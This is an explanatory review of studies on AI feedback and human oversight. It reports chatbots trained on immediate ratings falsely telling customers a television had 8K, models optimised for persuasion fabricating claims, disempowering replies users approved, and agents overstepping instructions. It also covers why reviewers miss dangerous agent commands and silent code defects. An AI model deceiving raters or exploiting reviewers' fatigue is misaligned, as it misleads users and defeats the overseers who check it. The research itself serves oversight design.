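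Training on other human reactions can have the same effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models for how far they changed a person's beliefs, regardless of how they did it. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially, including fabrication, some of it deceptive and some with no sign of intent to deceive. The researchers improved both honesty and persuasiveness by guiding the model towards acceptable strategies, starting from a stronger model and including alignment in the reward. Developers can therefore sometimes remove the bad incentive without losing effectiveness, but someone has to specify which methods count as bad.

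### Foresight and hindsight

Another way to improve a rating is to ask for it after the rater has seen what happened. A shopper who has just talked to a chatbot about buying a television has to guess whether its advice was good, and the chatbot can influence that guess. After delivery, the shopper can judge the advice by looking at the television itself.

The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues formalise this difference. The foresight value of an interaction is how well the person expects things to turn out, given what they believe after it. The hindsight value is how well things should turn out according to a simulation that does not depend on what the AI said. In simplified form:

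foresight value = sum over possible situations of (person's belief in the situation × its usefulness)

hindsight value = sum over possible situations of (probability in the simulation × its usefulness)

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying the cheapest one that has it is worth 1, and buying one without it is worth −1. If a chatbot convinces the customer that a cheap model is 95% likely to have 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90. If the television does not have 8K, the hindsight value is −1. Persuasion alone can increase the foresight value, but the hindsight value increases only if the chatbot helps the customer make a better choice.

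Some consequences take longer to appear than others. If later benefits and harms count less by a factor γ at each step, and the benefit at any step lies between r_min and r_max, then seeing N steps ahead leaves out at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, the unseen future could change a comparison between two outcomes by up to 18 points if the rating is immediate (N = 0). This limit falls to 2.2 points after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. A buyer would notice on the first day that a television lacks 8K, but the effects of bad career advice might take years to appear, so a short wait would reveal far less about the advice.

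Waiting for real consequences would slow down training and expose people to harm. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet the requirement, and collected the rating after the simulation. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The simulation can make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for telling the customer something false, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says.

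### The shopping adviser

Each customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask the chatbot about three products. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

In one example, televisions A and C had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Television B cost $1,010, but its listing did not give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C, which scores 1. Buying A would have scored 0.77, which is C's price divided by A's.

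Liang and colleagues tracked both measures during training. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the true usefulness of the purchases fell, but with simulated outcomes both rose. The table shows both measures for one of the chatbots, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What the ratings were based on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.97 | −0.71 |
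| A simulated outcome, from a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| A simulated outcome, from the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since only unsuitable purchases have a negative score, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Yet satisfaction was almost at the top of the scale. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but using it still removed most of the harm. Immediate feedback also lowered true utility in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

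The customers in these tests were simulated, and so was nearly all the feedback used for training. A language model with 70 billion parameters talked to two chatbots and chose the one it rated more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in 10 scenarios, with 30 participants on each, and the model agreed with the majority in all 10. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so in all 10. Comparing the model with majorities also hides disagreement among the participants.

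The 200-person study gives better evidence about human reactions. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of two chatbots and tried to buy a product in one of 10 scenarios. They could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price, or decide whether to buy. Buyers rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome, then chose whether to return the product.

| Averages in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
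|---|---|---|
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how useful their purchase was, though it did for the other chatbot. Training on immediate ratings had apparently made immediate satisfaction a poor measure of the resulting chatbot.

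The purchases were imaginary, and participants chose from a short menu of questions with prepared replies. Real customers might read the product page or get angrier about losing real money.

### Later is different from slower

The hindsight ratings in the human study were quick judgments. The whole session, including the conversation, the decision and both ratings, took participants a median of just under five minutes. They became better judges of the first chatbot because they had learned one fact.

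A customer who spent an hour rereading the conversation would not have learned that fact. The chatbot said the television had 8K, and nothing in the transcript contradicted it. More reflection might make customers more suspicious of sales talk in general, but they would then also trust honest chatbots less. In drift-diffusion terms, the transcript is misleading evidence, and learning the outcome reverses the drift.

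Liang and colleagues did not include a group that reflected longer without seeing the outcome, so their study can't compare the two remedies directly. Reflection should help more when the answer itself contains clues, such as a contradiction or a quotation that the rater can look up.

Customers who know the outcome can also be misled, because a good recommendation sometimes turns out badly by chance and they may blame the adviser. If luck affects good and bad advisers equally often, these errors make the ratings noisier but should average out over many customers.

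A problem is harder to fix when the outcome reveals only part of what went wrong. In one failure case from the shopping experiments, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and the racks did adjust, so the customer would have little reason to complain after learning the outcome, having overpaid by $180 without knowing it. Showing raters all the products' details would expose this, but real customers seldom see everything an adviser left out.

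### Approval now and regret later

Outside the laboratory, people seem to lower their ratings after using an AI's answers, though the evidence is limited. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate conversations with chatbots about topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When a participant later opened a seemingly related email, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for a new rating. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average.

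Trust ratings changed in 40 of the pairs and fell in 32. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 pairs and fell in 20. Relevance ratings changed most often, in 54 pairs, but fell in only 36. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and one significant result among five reported measures could easily be due to chance. Ratings that start high also have more room to fall than to rise, and there was no comparison group that simply rated the same conversations twice.

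The participants' explanations may be more informative than the totals. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed it. Others ran the code, tried the recipe or compared the answer with another source. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that new evidence explained the revisions better than the passage of time alone. Not all the revisions were downward. One participant read several research papers after a conversation about a school project, then raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy.

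In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

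Approval was also above average when the conversation showed that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This contrast fits the idea that people withdraw their approval once they see the harm. But the contrast partly results from how the categories were defined, because the classifiers often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues also compared different conversations instead of following the same user over time, and users chose when to give feedback. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports that severe cases make up between 1 in 1,000 and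 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

Training does not necessarily reproduce everything that users click on. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, sampled up to 32 answers to each and selected those that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the selected ones were disempowering. Users appeared to prefer such answers, but the reward model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them.

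Ratings of single conversations may also miss harm that builds up gradually. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes a user who began with a speculative late-night chat and, days later, was neglecting sleep and food while the chatbot kept encouraging a sense of progress and urgency. Each reply might have earned a good rating at the time.

Developers could learn from what users do afterwards as well as from what they click. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. A returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a problem that the user could not see during the conversation. Politeness is also less likely to affect these outcomes, since customers may thank a chatbot that failed them but still return the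 wrong television. However, these signals arrive late and are biased too, because people also return things when they change their minds. The users who adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, so they had no reason to return anything.

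## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Developers can discard a bad rating and collect a better one, but an approval takes effect at once. A person who lets an agent delete the wrong files may be unable to recover them. The agent has also already proposed the action, and the person can accept it with one click.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and to overlook evidence against it. It can lead a person to follow the machine when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks, time limits and trust in the system make the bias more likely.

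Researchers first described the bias in aviation, and medical studies have since measured it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct software advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without it. Experience only partly protects people from the bias. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

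A programmer makes an error of commission by approving an agent's bad command, and may make an error of omission by checking nothing else after seeing the agent's tests pass.

### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. If roughly the same people see both, they are 13 times as likely to refuse a plan as a single action.

Perhaps people review plans carefully and prompts quickly. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and describes the whole task, so the user has good reason to think about what they want. A prompt interrupts the work and covers only one technical step. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script. All four concentrated hard during the planning. While the agent carried out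 the plan, two of them looked around the room, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. The study had very few participants, and the script produced the right file, so it can't show whether their skimming would have let an error through.

The contrast between prompts and plans could also have little to do with care. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed stopping, users with perfect judgment would produce the same figures. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it may be how users ask for changes. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. Anthropic doesn't report how long users spend on either decision.

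Careful review of a plan also has a weakness, because the agent can depart from the plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point to another shortcut from these interviews, treating the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do.

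### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The 1,053 paid testers to whom Anthropic showed one clearly dangerous command each were working in a special test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. (Only the displayed text of the prompt was different, so approving it did no damage.)

The testers caught only 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also says the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

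| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the classifier had failed. Stopping every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

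The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, but Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both false-alarm and miss rates for a previous version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. These figures imply a d′ of about 3.6, although the miss rate is based on only 9 missed actions.

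About 17% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered at least 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

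The testers also had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automatic mode as part of its product. It says that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company supports the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. But users could choose their mode, a model graded the harm, and the data exclude sessions that the safety system didn't flag. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that people can't review constant prompts safely, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about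 resisting attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Better results in eight seconds

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain words.

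One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so their false-alarm rate was 5.9%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.81 and a criterion of 0.66. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or just under eight seconds each.

So a quick judgment can catch more than half of the actions that overstep a user's instructions. It is hard to say why Anthropic's testers did so much worse. Yan's participants faced few prompts, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. The participants read about purchases and messages instead of commands, and had answered questions about their preferences beforehand. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travellers would welcome.

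For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight routine actions automatically, leaving only ten prompts. Seven of these were for excessive actions, and participants blocked 53.9% of those seven. Nearly halving the number of prompts brought no visible benefit, although even the full 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

The 35 people in the third group could make careful decisions in advance. Before the day began, they set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule always allowed the action, never allowed it, or required the assistant to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they left most decisions until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had explicitly approved 133. Yan recruited some of this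 group later without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

### Habit or reasonable trust?

Approval fatigue, in which people who have handled many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed software. People also accepted consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate.

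Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar habit in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such submissions. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but the code may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

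Yu and colleagues think habit explains this pattern better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers find fewer faults to comment on whether the code has improved or they have stopped looking. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. Habit could explain this, but so could an improvement in the agents, which were all updated during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out such an improvement.

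It can also be reasonable to flag less when bad actions are rare. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors:

c = (1 / d′) × ln[(share of good cases × cost of a false alarm) / (share of bad cases × cost of a miss)]

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.81, as in Yan's first group, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one action in 50 is bad, the reviewer should flag 90% of the bad actions and 30% of the good ones. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer should flag 36% of the bad actions and 1.5% of the good ones. The hit rate falls by more than half even though the reviewer is just as attentive and able.

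This probably doesn't explain the low hit rate in Anthropic's experiment, because the command was clearly dangerous. If reading it gave the testers a d′ of 4, the best policy would still catch 92% of such commands when one command in 1,000 is bad. Most testers probably didn't read the prompt, didn't understand it, or didn't care what happened in the test environment.

Some experienced users stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic usage data described by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Some may have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. That can work if they notice the trouble in time, but many errors in code give no such sign.

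### When the visible checks pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a check in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect but passed every supplied check. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

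Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where the defect remained unresolved, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not noticeably lower their confidence.

Bodily signals were no better as a warning. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ reliably between caught and missed defects. Overall, smart glasses recorded participants' eyes fixing on new points about 147 times a minute when they caught a defect and 167 times when they missed one. But this difference was reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, so gaze was not a reliable sign either. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a brief reaction to something suspicious.

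Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect also gives a person something to fix, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed defects. Participants who caught a defect went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but they could also have been daydreaming, since the log records only keystrokes.

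What participants checked mattered more than whether they checked at all. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got toward catching a defect this way.

| Step reached | Tasks, of 71 |
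|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. Overall, they fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced revealing evidence and 2 of the other 36. The people who thought of the right check may also have been better programmers, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. Participants caught 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, although they made additional checks in a similar share of tasks (about 92% and 91%). Their later checks were better targeted, and they interpreted the results more accurately.

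A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the second sequence, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that a single success can restore an overseer's trust.

Skill helped too. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Mitchell and colleagues worry that relying on agents will erode this skill. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice at handling failures as a system takes over more of their work.

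### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

People supervise agents that use websites as well as coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how 22 people dealt with websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through pre-ticked boxes and trick questions. Each person completed eight tasks alone. In eight others, they watched a recording of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, and could pause the recording or skip the task.

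Averaged over 16 kinds of manipulation, the share of people who avoided the trap rose from 72% when they worked alone to 85% when they supervised the agent. The rate rose for 10 kinds, stayed at 100% for 4 and fell for 2. It rose from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings and fell from 40% to 25% for unnecessary demands to register an account. About 11 people faced each kind in each condition, so the individual rates are rough.

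Yet people noticed less manipulation while supervising. They reported seeing none in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often avoided a trap because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. In signal detection terms, they may have lowered their threshold for stopping without getting better at recognising manipulation. The experiment can't test this because every page was manipulative, so there was no false-alarm rate. The agent may also account for some of the avoided traps, since Tang and colleagues had chosen the one that avoided the most by itself.

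Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product, but the screen didn't show whether it had compared prices.

### Three causes of the same click

A person may approve a bad action because they have too little time, have made approval a habit after many harmless prompts, or lack the evidence to judge it. A log records the same click in each case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

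Incident reports give a rough idea of how often the causes arise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. More time per prompt would not have helped users who saw no prompts, although many of them had probably turned the prompts off because there were too many.

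If people miss bad actions because they lack time, they should catch more when they get longer to look and nothing else changes. None of the approval experiments tested this by assigning people different amounts of time. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* set their own pace and still missed most of the silent defects, while Yan's participants caught many excessive actions in a few seconds each.

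If habit causes the misses, the same person should catch the same action when it comes early or just after a warning. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment and the brief alertness after a visible failure both fit this prediction, though each has a weakness as evidence. If reviewers lack the evidence they need, even a rested and suspicious one should fail until a test or a clearer description reveals the problem. The silent defects are the best support for this second explanation.

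One experiment could separate the three. Researchers would show each person one bad action and randomly vary how long the prompt is shown before the person can answer, how many harmless prompts come first, and whether the prompt states the action's consequences in plain words. If one of these changes raised the hit rate from 14% to 24%, a study with about 480 participants, fewer than half as many as Anthropic hired, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless actions.

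The causes need different remedies. A classifier that handles routine actions can reduce the number of prompts. Cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, can interrupt a habit. Neither provides missing evidence. A ten-second delay might help a hurried programmer read the billing code, but someone who spends it looking at a row of passed checks may only become more confident that the code is right. Testing the code with a charge and an equal refund would take about as long and would reveal the error.

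## Designs that make overseers stop and think

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Designers of advice-giving software have borrowed the idea to interrupt users who accept suggestions out of habit.

### Four ways to interrupt a judgment

Software can make people answer before it shows them the machine's suggestion. People who see the suggestion first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If they answer first, they can compare their answer with the suggestion, and a disagreement may make them look again. But they have to do the whole task themselves, even when the machine's suggestion is right.

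Another design hides the AI's suggestion behind a button, so that people first have to decide whether they need help. This may also make them more open to the advice, since people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for. The design achieves nothing if they press the button every time out of habit.

A compulsory wait delays people's decisions. A wait before the AI's suggestion appears gives them time to form their own answer, while a wait afterwards gives them time to check the suggestion or to think of reasons for accepting it.

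Asking people for reasons changes how they weigh a suggestion they have already seen. For example, they may have to say what it assumes, or what would happen if one of its steps failed. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a strict version, called a comprehension gate, that programmers have proposed. In one set-up, the coding agent quizzes developers about the code it has written and prevents them from saving the change to the project until they can explain it. Practitioners recommend these gates, but no experiment has shown that they work.

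### An experiment with meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer, making each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI named the ingredients on the plate and suggested four replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

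The experiment had 199 participants, and each worked with two designs. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, pressed a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Some people also worked without any AI. The table covers the first choice, finding the right ingredient. Its third row is calculated from the first two.

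| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The difference in how often people followed the wrong suggestion was smaller, at 0.36. People without any AI still did much better on these meals than people who used the forcing designs. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which interruption works best.

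Forcing did not improve performance over all the meals, because people also rejected more of the good suggestions. If disagreeing with the AI counts as flagging its suggestion, the share of bad suggestions flagged (the hit rate) rose from 36% to 52%, and the share of good ones flagged (the false-alarm rate) rose from 28% to 33%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. About a third of the extra catches came from a greater readiness to disagree, and the rest from telling good suggestions from bad ones more accurately. These estimates are rough because they rest on rounded averages.

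People found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less on average (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), though the difference in liking was not significant. Across designs, people did best on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system least.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped the first group more, but how much more depends on the measure. The share of people who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the change was not significant. For the ingredient alone, the gains were 21 and 17 percentage points. Only the first group liked forcing significantly less, which may be a problem for a company that wants its most careful reviewers to keep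 the feature switched on.

### Advice first or own answer first

Answering first takes time, which matters most to people who have little of it. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as prescribing tranquillisers for migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together. Participants had to work out some symptoms from others. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

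In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, but they could carry on. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no advice | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
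| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no advice | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without the timer, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice or gave their own answer first. With the timer, people who saw the advice first followed much more of the flawed advice, but they were 14 seconds faster per alien and scored about as well. At these rates, people under time pressure who saw the advice first would treat 88 aliens in an hour, earn about 65 points and accept about 21 flawed recommendations. Those who answered first would treat 65 aliens, earn about 50 points and accept about 12 flawed recommendations. The better order depends on whether bad prescriptions or delays in treatment are the greater danger.

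A fourth group got the advice before their own answer on some aliens, after it on others, and not at all on the rest. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the people in this group who were most inclined to follow the AI scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about as well either way. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again. However, people's tendency to follow flawed advice was stable, and their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the last ten. An interface could therefore use early behaviour to identify who needs slowing down. Need for cognition was only weakly related to the tendency to follow flawed advice, perhaps because puzzles make almost everybody think.

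Two recent medical experiments found no benefit from answering before consulting the AI. In one, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who first worked alone scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that consulted it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors who kept their own opinions were probably often keeping the worse answer.

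In the experiment, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway, a problem the simulated advisers didn't have. A chatbot that agrees for this reason provides no second opinion, so a safer design would withhold the person's answer from the model until both have answered.

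The other experiment resembles oversight more closely because the AI malfunctioned. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI was 96% accurate. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

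In the last block, people who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65% of the time, and people who answered first were right only 52%. The AI was always wrong by then, so the second group ended up agreeing with it on nearly half of the recordings. Their unassisted first answers had not become less accurate over the session, and in this block they were more accurate than their final answers, because people had switched from right answers to wrong ones.

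Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. A disagreement may make people think again without showing them who is mistaken. Only 6 of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had got worse. With 24 people in each group, the advantage of seeing the AI first could be due to chance. The last block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may itself have confused people.

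### More time where the machine is unsure

If time is scarce, a reviewer could spend it on the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), using predictions about whether students would pass a course. They first checked whether more time helps. After 15 practice cases, 47 people judged 36 students while seeing an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. In eight cases of medium difficulty, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

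People rejected 48% of the predictions that the researchers had reversed when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so extra time did not simply make them more suspicious. But about 7 of those 28 other predictions were the AI's ordinary mistakes. Extra time helped people find errors that the researchers had planted where the practice cases had prepared them to notice, but there is little sign that it helped them find the ordinary mistakes.

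The second experiment, with 479 people, used only the AI's own mistakes. The AI lacked three facts that the participants could see, such as how many hours a student studied. People in one group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time, with one group's time spread evenly and the other's at random.

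| | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Same time for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Long and short times at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More time, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

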